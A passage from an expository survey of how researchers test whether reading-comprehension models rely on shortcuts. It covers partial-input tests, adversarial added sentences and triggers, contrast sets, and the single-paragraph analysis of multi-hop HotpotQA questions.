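In the most systematic study of this kind, *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) listed 12 reading skills and, for each one, a way to remove the information it depends on. For example, they shuffled the words to test whether questions require an understanding of word order. If any model answers a question correctly both before and after the change, the question does not require that skill. A model's failure after the change does not show that the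 skill is required, because another model might succeed. They tested BERT with all 12 changes on ten datasets, and the table shows some of the results.

| Change to the text | SQuAD (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | RACE (accuracy) | Average relative loss, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 63.6 | 68.8 | – |
| Logical words such as "not" and "if" dropped | 91.0 | 62.1 | 67.7 | 1.3% |
| Sentence order shuffled | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8 | 4.6% |
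| Function words such as "the" and "of" dropped | 80.7 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 10.8% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7 | 21.5% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7 | 38.4% |
| Every word replaced by a code | 61.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 | 52.6% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Each code consisted of a part of speech and a number, and a word kept the same code throughout an example. One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858. Even with words in the question replaced by codes such as "noun7" and "verb4", BERT returned the three codes that stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". It was trained on coded text and had no information about what the words meant, so it presumably matched codes between question and passage. On RACE, the same change reduced accuracy almost to chance, because the options share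 too few words with the passage.

For most of the other changes, BERT had trained on intact text, which inflates the losses. When Sugawara and colleagues retrained it on sentences with shuffled words, the average loss fell from 21.5% to 8.2%.

A model can lose little accuracy without relying on a shortcut, because ordinary text is redundant and people can follow it with many words missing. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from RACE that BERT had answered correctly, and checked whether a person could still find grounds for the answer in the altered text. Without function words, a person could do so for all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the RACE questions. Fully shuffled RACE passages gave more reason to suspect a shortcut, since people could solve only 30% of the questions while BERT still got 75% right. BERT may have used cues in the options that people don't notice,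 though 20 questions are a small sample.

### What high and low scores show

A high partial-input score shows that the dataset permits a shortcut, but a model given the full input may not use it, as Srikanth and Rudinger found when they rewrote the premises of inference examples. They compare this to teaching a person a task from examples with the context removed. The person would have to rely on the remaining cues, but might learn to do the task properly from complete examples. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* tests whether a full-input model relies on the question alone by swapping in an unrelated passage and checking whether the model switches to "no answer".

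Low scores are also easy to misread. A cue may lie in the combination of two parts, where no partial-input model can find it. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial version of the inference dataset SNLI. They add one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
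| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label occurs once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone helps a model predict the label. If the examples contain only code words, a premise-only or hypothesis-only model can't beat chance, but a model that sees both parts can score 100% by learning the label for each pair, without understanding a sentence.

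Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with the full input. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and in similar training examples the children are smiling at a camera. A person might make the same guess, so whether the noun is an artefact or weak evidence is debatable, but using it this way is certainly not the inference the dataset was meant to test.

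The wording that a SQuAD question shares with its passage is a cue of the same kind. Finding it requires both texts, so Kaushik and Lipton's partial-input models could not reveal it, but the test with coded words did.

### Models that already know the answer

In early partial-input tests, a good score without the passage pointed to a cue in the question or the options. A pre-trained model, however, may already know the answer. Sugawara and colleagues found a related problem with SWAG, a dataset in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence. BERT scored 85.4% with the full input and 74.9% after retraining without the opening sentence. The language model that wrote SWAG's options had trained on a collection of books that BERT had also trained on, so the researchers suspected that BERT recognised the material.

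General knowledge can help a model answer questions about a passage it has never seen. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained the text encoder ELECTRA on RACE++, an extended version of RACE, without the passages. It reached 57.3% accuracy, compared with 85.0% with passages and 25% by chance. The same no-passage model scored 54.0% on a different dataset, CosmosQA, so it had learned more than the quirks of RACE++. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and general knowledge rules out the option David because it is usually a male name.

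To find such questions, Liusie and colleagues measure how uncertain the no-passage model is. If it gives the options probabilities p, the effective number of options is

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model considers four options equally likely, the entropy of its prediction (H) is 2 bits and the effective number of options (N) is 4. If it has narrowed the choice to two equally likely options, H is 1 and N is 2. Three graduate students answered 200 RACE++ questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest N and 32% on the 100 with the highest, so people can use much of the same knowledge as the model.

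A model's score without the passage can also change how we interpret its score with the passage. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) tested a similar system on English examinations at four levels. At the easiest level, B1, the system scored 90.4% with the passage and 50.4% without it. At the advanced level, C1, it scored 56.9% with the passage and 51.4% without it, so the passage added only 5.5 percentage points, compared with 40 at B1.

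A common control for large language models is to ask each question without the passage first. *FutureBench* (2026) tells the model to abstain if it doesn't know, then sorts the questions into known and unknown separately for each model. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tells six leading models to guess. It separates questions with two possible answers, where lucky guesses would account for about 3% of the whole test, from questions that require a specific name, date or value. Telling a model to abstain may miss answers it has partly learned, while forcing it to guess counts some lucky answers as knowledge.

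A model may have seen the passage during training, so discarding the questions it can answer without the passage does not remove every effect of memory. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) discarded those questions, then tested models on later revisions of the Wikipedia passages that preserved the answer. On the yes/no dataset BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 scored 71.1% on the passages most similar to its training text and 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline as similarity fell.

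A score of 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the filter kept only questions that the model had failed to answer correctly on its own. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would therefore score close to zero. Wu and colleagues could run this test only on models with public training data, which were weaker than the leading models of the time.

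Another control is to use text that is newer than the model. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions from recent news, and people who had not read the articles answered only 10% of the questions correctly. Given the articles, models with more than roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters scored almost perfectly. New text prevents a model from remembering the answer, but not from making an educated guess. *Beyond Facts* (2026) asked models to estimate the distribution of opinions in viewers' comments and found that they could make informative guesses about unfamiliar subjects from basic facts alone. Sugawara and colleagues had suggested fictional texts for this reason, and other researchers use passages that contradict what a model remembers.

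### Answering from the options alone

Multiple-choice tests for large language models often have no passage, so the equivalent experiment is to hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four models and three benchmarks: the science test ARC, the knowledge test MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. They put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of retraining the models. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most frequent letter. LLaMA-2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answers.

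Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **Memory of the test.** They showed the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do better than guess. The models almost never did. This control can't detect a model that remembers the answer but not its letter.
- **Preference for single options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options, so they must have gained something by comparing them.
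- **Guessing the question.** They asked the models to work out a question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC items where LLaMA-2 chose the right answer this way and its question was answerable. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the original.

Training on the options makes the cues easier to exploit. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone and reports high accuracy on popular benchmarks. Stronger models can do well without such training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, GPT-5 saw only the options and scored 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the options, and in 25 of 36 when they also saw the question.

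Some of these successes were clearly shallow. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model chose the bottle. In other cases, models reconstructed the missing question. When a model tried this on ARC and answered correctly, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. The model may have inferred the question, or it may have seen it in training, which the experiment could not rule out.

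*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. Three models try to answer from the options alone and guess the question. The check flags a shortcut only if most of them answer correctly and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. *BenchMarker* also searches the web for each test item, treating a match as a rough sign that the item may be in training data. The search found 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Across the benchmarks, models tended to score higher on items that were online. Human annotators agreed with 86% of the matches, but the search missed many other items, so the true share online may be higher.

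## What happens when the passage, question or options are altered?

To find out whether a model relies on a cue when it sees the complete example, researchers alter the example and compare the model's answers before and after.

In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) use a two-sentence passage to illustrate what can go wrong. According to the passage, New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s, while Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. The question asks for the largest American city in the 1790s.

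| Edit to the question | Correct answer | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | New York | – |
| "1790s" becomes "nineties of the 18th century" | New York | Philadelphia |
| "1790s" becomes "1780s" | Philadelphia | New York |
| "America" becomes "Canada" | None in the text | New York |

A model that switches to Philadelphia when only the wording has changed is too sensitive to wording. The opposite error is to keep answering New York after the date or the country has changed, which means the model is ignoring a change of meaning.

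Ho and colleagues sort tests of this kind by whether the correct answer stays the same or changes. This does not quite match the division between the two mistakes. The best-known test adds a sentence that resembles the correct answer without changing that answer, yet a model misled by the added sentence has ignored a difference in meaning.

### Adding a look-alike sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced this test, called AddSent, and used it to make the challenge set Adversarial SQuAD. AddSent builds the extra sentence from the question in four steps:

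1. Change the meaning of the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar words. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Invent an answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang chose one fake answer for each of 26 types, and for this question the program picks "Central Park".
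3. Combine the two into a statement. About 50 handwritten rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people check the result. Five crowdworkers separately correct the sentence, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then adds each approved sentence in turn to the end of the passage and keeps the one that gives the model its worst score. The sentence shares most of its words with the question, but it is about a different company and market, so a careful reader would ignore it.

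Jia and Liang call the score on such examples adversarial accuracy:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here D is the test set, and p, q and a are the passage, question and reference answer of one example. The adversary A turns them into an altered example, and v is the F1 score of model f's answer to that altered example. Without A, the formula gives the ordinary F1 score. The adversarial score is meaningful only if a person would still accept the reference answer and the altered example stays close to the original.

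Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. When their AddSent test added a distracting sentence to each passage, the models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this drop overstates how much the added sentences confused them. AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people who answer five versions will sometimes make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Jia and Liang therefore made a second test, AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence chosen at random. On this test, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged 46.6.

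Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models answered correctly before a sentence was added to the passage and incorrectly afterward. In 96.6% of these cases, the model's new answer was text from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3%.

The questions that the models still got right also suggest that they rely on matching words. An ensemble of BiDAF models did better when the original passage repeated a phrase from the question. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, perhaps because changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with little wording in common with it, making the sentence less likely to mislead the model.

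Jia and Liang's other main test, AddAny, doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and tries replacing each one with another common word or a word from the question. It keeps the replacements that most reduce the model's expected F1. The resulting gibberish lowered the average F1 of the four main models from 75.7 to 6.7.

AddAny mostly finds weaknesses of one particular model. Strings built to mislead a single BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8, but another model, Match-LSTM, still scored 58.4 on them. AddSent sentences chosen to mislead BiDAF affected both models about equally, with scores of 34.3 for BiDAF and 32.7 for Match-LSTM. AddSent is therefore better evidence of a shortcut that many models share. Researchers later varied the position of the added sentence, or added whole paragraphs to HotpotQA.

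### Rewording the question

Jia and Liang did not paraphrase the questions because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so accurate paraphrases are hard to produce automatically. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) generated paraphrases by translating text into another language and back. They looked for small wording changes that altered a model's answer and turned the most effective ones into general rules. They also asked experts to write such rules, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the automatically generated rules succeeded more often than the experts' rules.

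When a paraphrased question changes a model's answer, the model is unstable, but the change doesn't show which cue the model relied on. Gan and Ng (2019) made two sets of paraphrases, one of which can identify a cue. According to Ho and colleagues, the paraphrases in one set stayed close to the original question, while those in the other used words that appear near a wrong candidate in the passage. A model that matches wording should be drawn towards that candidate. The models did worse on both sets.

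### One string for every passage

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for a single string, or trigger, that would mislead a model on any passage. They first fixed a target answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where". A program then repeatedly replaced the words around the target with ones that made BiDAF more likely to give that answer across many examples. It chose replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each word would affect the model's error.

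When a trigger containing "new york" was placed before the passage, BiDAF gave "new york" as the answer to 46.7% of the "where" questions in SQuAD's development set. Adding the target answer without the trigger's other words was much less effective. Those words also worked with other places, and the success rate was 49.2% when only "new york" was changed to "los angeles".

Wallace and colleagues then cut each question down to its question word, as Sugawara and colleagues had done in their tests of answer type. With only that word left, the trigger succeeded every time on "who", "when" and "where" questions, so BiDAF was choosing the target largely because it looked like the right type of answer. The rest of the question evidently made the trigger less effective, since it failed on more than half of the complete "where" questions.

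They also tested whether the triggers work only because they contain words that often appear next to answers in SQuAD, such as "because" before the answer to a "why" question. They built new strings from such words, but even the best one was only slightly more effective than the target answer alone. These word associations therefore can't fully explain why the triggers work.

Ho and colleagues repeat the claim in the paper's abstract that triggers can control the answers to 72% of "why" questions. That figure matches the result for a shortened trigger on a version of BiDAF that represents words differently, using ELMo. The original "why" trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time on the BiDAF model it was built for.

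### Four changes to RACE

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) altered the 4,934 questions in the RACE test set in four ways to make the AdvRACE benchmark. One method, a form of AddSent, combines altered questions with RACE's own wrong options to form sentences and inserts two of them into the passage. Another swaps neighbouring letters in important words, so that "parking" becomes "pakring". The other two replace the wrong options, one with phrases that a model extracts from the passage and the other with options that a model writes.

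| Test set | BERT | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Added sentences | 25.5 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| Swapped letters | 48.8 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Options taken from the passage | 32.9 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
| Options written by a model | 56.3 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

When sentences were added, BERT scored no better than chance (25%). ALBERT had more trouble with options taken from the passage. The correct answers in RACE are usually not word-for-word quotations, so a model that relies on matching text will favour an extracted phrase over the correct option. Si and colleagues give the same explanation.

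A drop in performance on text with swapped letters is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a model may fail to recognise the misspelt words whether or not it was using a cue.

### Questions and passages that no longer make sense

In *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) damaged DROP examples until a model should no longer be able to answer them. A model that still gives the original answer may be relying on a shortcut, whereas in the tests so far a wrong answer counts as a failure. Ho and colleagues nevertheless list the study with those in which the answer stays the same.

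Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested models from the DROP leaderboard on 6,848 questions that need numerical reasoning. In one test, they shuffled the words of each question. For example, a question about how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100 then began "10000 for from years to decrease it population". Most models still had an F1 between about 35 and 61. NeRd, which answers by writing a small program, fell from 79.0 on the intact questions to about 61.

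These scores are less alarming than they look, because shuffling keeps every word. A person could probably still understand the shuffled question about the population. The models don't need normal word order, but the words alone may be enough to identify the task.

Next they kept the questions intact and replaced each passage with an unrelated one. On comparison questions, such as whether households or people are the larger group, NeRd still correctly answered about 72% of those it had previously got right. NAQANet, an older model, still correctly answered at least 95% of those it had previously got right.

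A model that picked one of the two groups at random would keep about half of its correct answers. The model MTMSN kept 56–58%, which is little better than guessing. NAQANet's result can't be luck, and its answers must have depended almost entirely on the question. Any ordinary census counts more people than households, so a model can learn this answer without using the figures. NumNet+, which represents each number in the passage separately, kept only 16–28%.

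### Contrast sets

A model that never changed its answer would do well on paraphrases and added sentences. To detect such a model, a test has to include edits that change the correct answer.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small changes to its test examples, usually so that the answer changed. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The editors might replace "shortest" with "longest" in a DROP question, or turn "How many countries" into "Which countries". Because the edits are small, most of the original cues remain, but they now point to the wrong answer.

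The main score is consistency, which gives no partial credit within a set:

consistency = (contrast sets with every answer correct) / (all contrast sets)

The table shows results for four reading-comprehension datasets. Quoref tests whether a model can tell which person or thing an expression refers to, and ROPES tests whether it can apply a passage's explanation to a new situation. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ.

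| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |

Consistency scores are hard to compare across datasets because a model is more likely to miss a question in a larger set. The average BoolQ set has almost six questions, and RoBERTa had to answer all of them correctly to get credit. It still did so for a larger share of sets than MTMSN did on DROP, where the sets are much smaller.

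Some of the DROP edits added steps of reasoning, but this alone probably doesn't explain why the new questions were harder for MTMSN. The model did better on questions with added steps (67.5 F1) than on those where the editors had only changed the order of events (47.3 F1). DROP questions about the order of events usually mention them in the same order as the passage, and the editors deliberately broke this pattern.

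Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can only show that a model fails. A model that passes may still rely on a cue that the editors did not think of.

### Changing what a passage means

A model may also fail on an edited passage for reasons unrelated to the edit, for example because the passage's topic differs from the training data. To account for this in their test, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, used templates to generate three versions of each report of a fictitious football match. In one example, the question is "Who scored the farthest goal?"

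| Version | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Naomi Daniel curled in a goal from 26 metres | Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres | Naomi Daniel |
| Edited | Naomi Daniel almost curled in a goal from 26 metres | Unchanged | Amanda Collins |
| Control | Deleted | Unchanged | Amanda Collins |

The word "almost" means that Daniel did not score, so Collins's goal becomes the farthest. A model that picks the name next to the largest distance will answer the original and the control correctly but get the edited version wrong. If a model fails on the original or the control, it may not understand this kind of question at all, so its answer to the edited version is little evidence of whether it uses this shortcut.

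The score, called DICE, therefore leaves those cases out. If B, I and C are the sets of examples for which a model answers the original, edited and control version correctly, then

DICE = |B ∩ I ∩ C| / |B ∩ C|

If a model answers both the original and the control correctly for 100 examples, and also answers the edited version correctly for 20 of them, its DICE score is 20%.

Schlegel and colleagues trained 12 types of model on SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA or DROP, then tested them on 4,200 such triples. The researchers used these four datasets only for training, though Ho and colleagues list them as the ones that were edited. The average DICE score was 19%, and the best was 40%, for a large version of ALBERT trained on DROP. In 82% of the errors that count towards DICE, the model gave the answer to the original version. A model confused by the edit would have given more varied wrong answers, so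 the models were mostly ignoring it.

Edits with words such as "almost" were the hardest, with an average score of 14%. These words appeared in 5–22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset. But when Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions whose answers were close to such a word, they found only one where the word affected the answer. A model could therefore ignore these words in training and make almost no extra errors.

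### Changing the steps a question requires

Contrast sets take time to write, typically one to three minutes per example. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, automated the process for questions. Their system has four stages:

1. A language model breaks the question into steps. For a question about which of two galleries was founded first, the steps are to find the first founding date, find the second and pick the earlier one.
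2. A rule changes, removes or adds a step. Here, it replaces the comparison in the last step with a subtraction.
3. A second language model turns the new steps into a question, which now asks how many years after the first gallery the second was founded.
4. The system works out the new answer, either from the old one or by answering each step with a reading-comprehension model.

When the questions were altered but the passage stayed the same, the F1 of TASE, a model built for DROP, fell from 83.5 to 54.8, and the F1 of a BERT-based model trained on HotpotQA fell from 82.2 to 49.9.

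One rule changes a question asking whether two things are both true into one asking whether neither is, and it gives the clearest sign of a model ignoring the change. If the original answer was "yes", the new answer must be "no". The BERT-based model lost 80 to 90 points on these questions, as it would if it had kept answering "yes". UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, did not have this problem. It did badly on questions that required arithmetic, but that may show a missing skill rather than a shortcut.

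Another approach is to ask a question that follows from the model's first answer. A model that answers "Prague" when asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880 should answer "Tesla" when asked who moved to Prague that year. Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) generated such questions automatically and, according to Ho and colleagues, found that models often lacked real comprehension even where their original answers were correct. Because the two questions express the same fact, inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones, which a model can produce by matching the same words without reading the passage properly.

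### Questions written against a live model

Another way to find a model's weaknesses is to have people write questions that it answers badly. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write questions about SQuAD passages and mark the correct answers, while a model tried to answer each question. If the model's answer had an F1 above 40%, the worker had to try again. The questions that passed this test became the dataset AdversarialQA, which has 12,000 questions written against each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

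The questions shared less wording with their passages than ordinary SQuAD questions do. The longest shared phrase averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD but 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. The workers had apparently discovered that matching words helped the model, though the instructions also told them to avoid words from the passage.

RoBERTa scored low on the questions written against it partly because the workers kept only questions that it got wrong. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same model on the same data from a different random start, its exact match rose from 0 to about 16%, so some of the original errors were due to chance in training. BERT can be compared with people more fairly because it was not used to select these questions. After training on SQuAD, it had an F1 of 28.9 on them, compared with 73.7 for people.

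AdversarialQA shows that these models were much weaker than their SQuAD scores suggested, but it doesn't show which shortcut was responsible. Its questions are new, so there are no nearly identical originals to compare them with. Many also need background knowledge or several steps of inference, so a model might fail them without relying on any shortcut.

### Are altered examples fair?

An edit can make the reference answer wrong, so that the test penalises a model for answering correctly. Most of the researchers therefore had people check at least some of their examples.

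| Test | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRACE | Professional annotators, 50 questions per test set | 98–100% could be answered |
| Contrast sets, Quoref | Researchers who had not written the edits | 88.4 F1, against 95.2 on the originals |
| Edited football reports | Crowdworkers, 100 edited reports | 87% answered correctly |
| Break, Perturb, Build | Three crowdworkers per question | 85–90% valid |
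| AdversarialQA | Three further crowdworkers per question | 83–88% answerable by at least one |

Geva and colleagues also measured how much invalid questions affected their results. TASE scored 83.5 on the original DROP development set, 57.3 on an unchecked sample of edited questions, and 65.9 on approved questions with the same mix of edits. Invalid questions therefore account for roughly a third of the drop from 83.5 to 57.3.

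The human checks on these altered tests are incomplete. Gardner and colleagues tested people on the contrast sets for only four of their ten datasets, and DROP, where the model's score fell furthest, was not among them. One AdvRACE question is about what a boy was trying to persuade a town councillor to do. The correct answer is to provide money for a skateboard park, but one of the new wrong options, taken from the boy's own appeal, mentions repairing the fence to make a good place for the park. A reader might hesitate over this option. The AdvRACE check covered only 50 questions per test set, so a few such cases could easily go unnoticed.

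Critics can also object that an example is valid but unnatural. Ho and colleagues rate each method by whether its examples could occur in the real world. They count paraphrased questions as natural, but not AddSent, universal triggers or the edited football reports. They also rate contrast sets as unnatural, although experts wrote them by hand and tried to stay close to the original data. Triggers are the most clearly unnatural. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that earlier ones are ungrammatical and easy to detect with simple rules.

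Unnatural text is a problem for predicting how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because few real passages end with a sentence designed to mislead. It matters less for finding out how a model chooses its answers. If a model takes its answer from an added sentence that people can easily dismiss, it has failed to distinguish an answer from text that resembles one. Unfamiliar text might still confuse a model in other ways, so the controls in the football test are valuable.

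### Altered text and current language models

All the scores in this section come from models of 2021 or earlier. Current language models handle some kinds of irrelevant text well, as GPT-5 did in the long-document tests by Banerjee and colleagues. But unlike AddSent sentences, the surrounding text in those tests was not written to resemble an answer, so GPT-5's success doesn't show that it would ignore text that was.

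Tests that change the answer are harder to interpret for current models, because the models may have learned the original fact in training. For some of the DROP contrast sets, for example, editors changed the dates in passages about wars to reorder the events, which can make a passage contradict the historical record. If a language model gives the original order, it may have missed the new dates, or it may have detected them but answered from what it learned in training. Both count as errors in reading comprehension, since the answer is supposed to come from the passage, but only the first is a failure to detect the change.

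Asking the question without the passage helps to show whether the model answered from memory or overlooked the edit. If it gives the historical order without the passage, its answer to the edited passage may also come from memory. If it doesn't know the order, it more likely overlooked the edit. Wu and colleagues' test with revised Wikipedia passages does not settle this, because their revisions preserved the correct answer.

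Schlegel and colleagues' invented matches avoid this conflict. If a model names Naomi Daniel after reading that she "almost" scored, it can only have got her name from the passage.

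## Do multi-hop questions require combining facts?

How hard a multi-hop question is to answer by a shortcut depends a lot on the other text supplied with it. Having the facts that lead to the answer in different passages should make shortcuts harder, but if only one passage contains anything that looks like an answer, a model can pick that answer without using the other passages. Most of the evidence on this comes from HotpotQA.

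### Bridge and comparison questions

Yang and colleagues showed each HotpotQA crowdworker the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. For a bridge question, one article linked to the other, and the subject of the linked article was usually the bridge entity, like Thom Yorke in the Radiohead example. For a comparison question, both articles came from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a question about how the two differed or whether they had something in common.

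Some comparison questions can be answered from only one of the two articles. The article on Iron Maiden, for example, is enough to tell which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK. Yang and colleagues therefore had workers write some yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. The researchers examined 100 finished questions and judged that only about 6% could be answered from one of the two paragraphs.

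The keyword search for distractors used the finished question, so a worker couldn't check whether any distractor offered a competing answer. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong with a question that asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were formerly called pygmy chimpanzees.

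The keyword search returned paragraphs about other places with French names, such as Guadeloupe National Park and a small island near Saint-Barthélemy. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without learning what the reserve protects.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

To find out how many questions have this weakness, Min and colleagues built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. Their single-paragraph BERT works in four steps:

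1. It reads the question with one paragraph and finds the likeliest answer span in it.
2. It gives the paragraph four scores, for the answer being a span, "yes", "no" or absent.
3. It repeats this for all ten paragraphs and chooses the one with the lowest score for "absent".
4. It returns the span, "yes" or "no" from that paragraph, whichever scored highest.

If y(i) is the "absent" score of paragraph i, the third step is

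chosen paragraph = argmin over i of y(i)

The model reached an F1 of 67.08 on HotpotQA's validation set. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76 on the hidden test set. A model could therefore come close to the best systems without connecting any facts, although this doesn't show that the other systems worked the same way.

The model had more trouble with comparison questions, which Min and colleagues sorted with automatic rules:

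| What the comparison requires | Example | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | Which of two writers was born first? | 45% | 54.46 |
| Sometimes both | Are two publications both magazines? | 36% | 56.16 |
| One paragraph | Which of two writers was from England? | 17% | 70.54 |

Most of these questions have only two possible answers, so scores of about 55 are close to what guessing would achieve. In the second group, one paragraph is enough if it shows that the first publication is not a magazine. Otherwise, the reader must also check the other paragraph.

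HotpotQA also has an open-domain setting, where a system has to find the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs itself. Single-paragraph BERT scored only 38.40 in this setting, but much of the drop came from the keyword search, so it doesn't show that the questions require two facts. The search missed the bonobo paragraph, for example, because the question never mentions bonobos. The model scored 39.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53.12 when Min and colleagues added the two needed paragraphs to those 500. A single-paragraph model could therefore still answer many questions among hundreds of distractors.

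### Why one paragraph is often enough

People can also answer many multi-hop questions without one of the facts. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions, each with all ten paragraphs, to graduate students in natural language processing, who scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw the same questions without the paragraph that identifies the bridge entity and scored 82.06 F1.

The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

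| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both facts | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | 27% |
| Weak distractors | What government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? | 35% |
| Redundant evidence | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26% |
| Single-hop | When did a particular album by the band Poison come out? | 8% |
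| Faulty answer | – | 4% |

The Hefferline question requires both facts because several of its ten paragraphs mention universities. In the Corliss Archer example, the paragraphs include only one actress with a government post, so the question can be answered without knowing which film she appeared in.

Min and colleagues' figure of 8% for single-hop questions is close to Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6%. But Min and colleagues also found that 61% of the bridge questions are worded as two steps yet can be answered without taking both.

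The questions in this 61% are not all equally flawed. A reader who ignores the film and picks the only actress with a government post is guessing, and the guess could fail if a distractor described another actress who held one. The question about Kaiser Ventures also describes the company's founder, but the company had only one. A reader who finds the founder's name has therefore properly answered the question, and no choice of distractors would make the description necessary.

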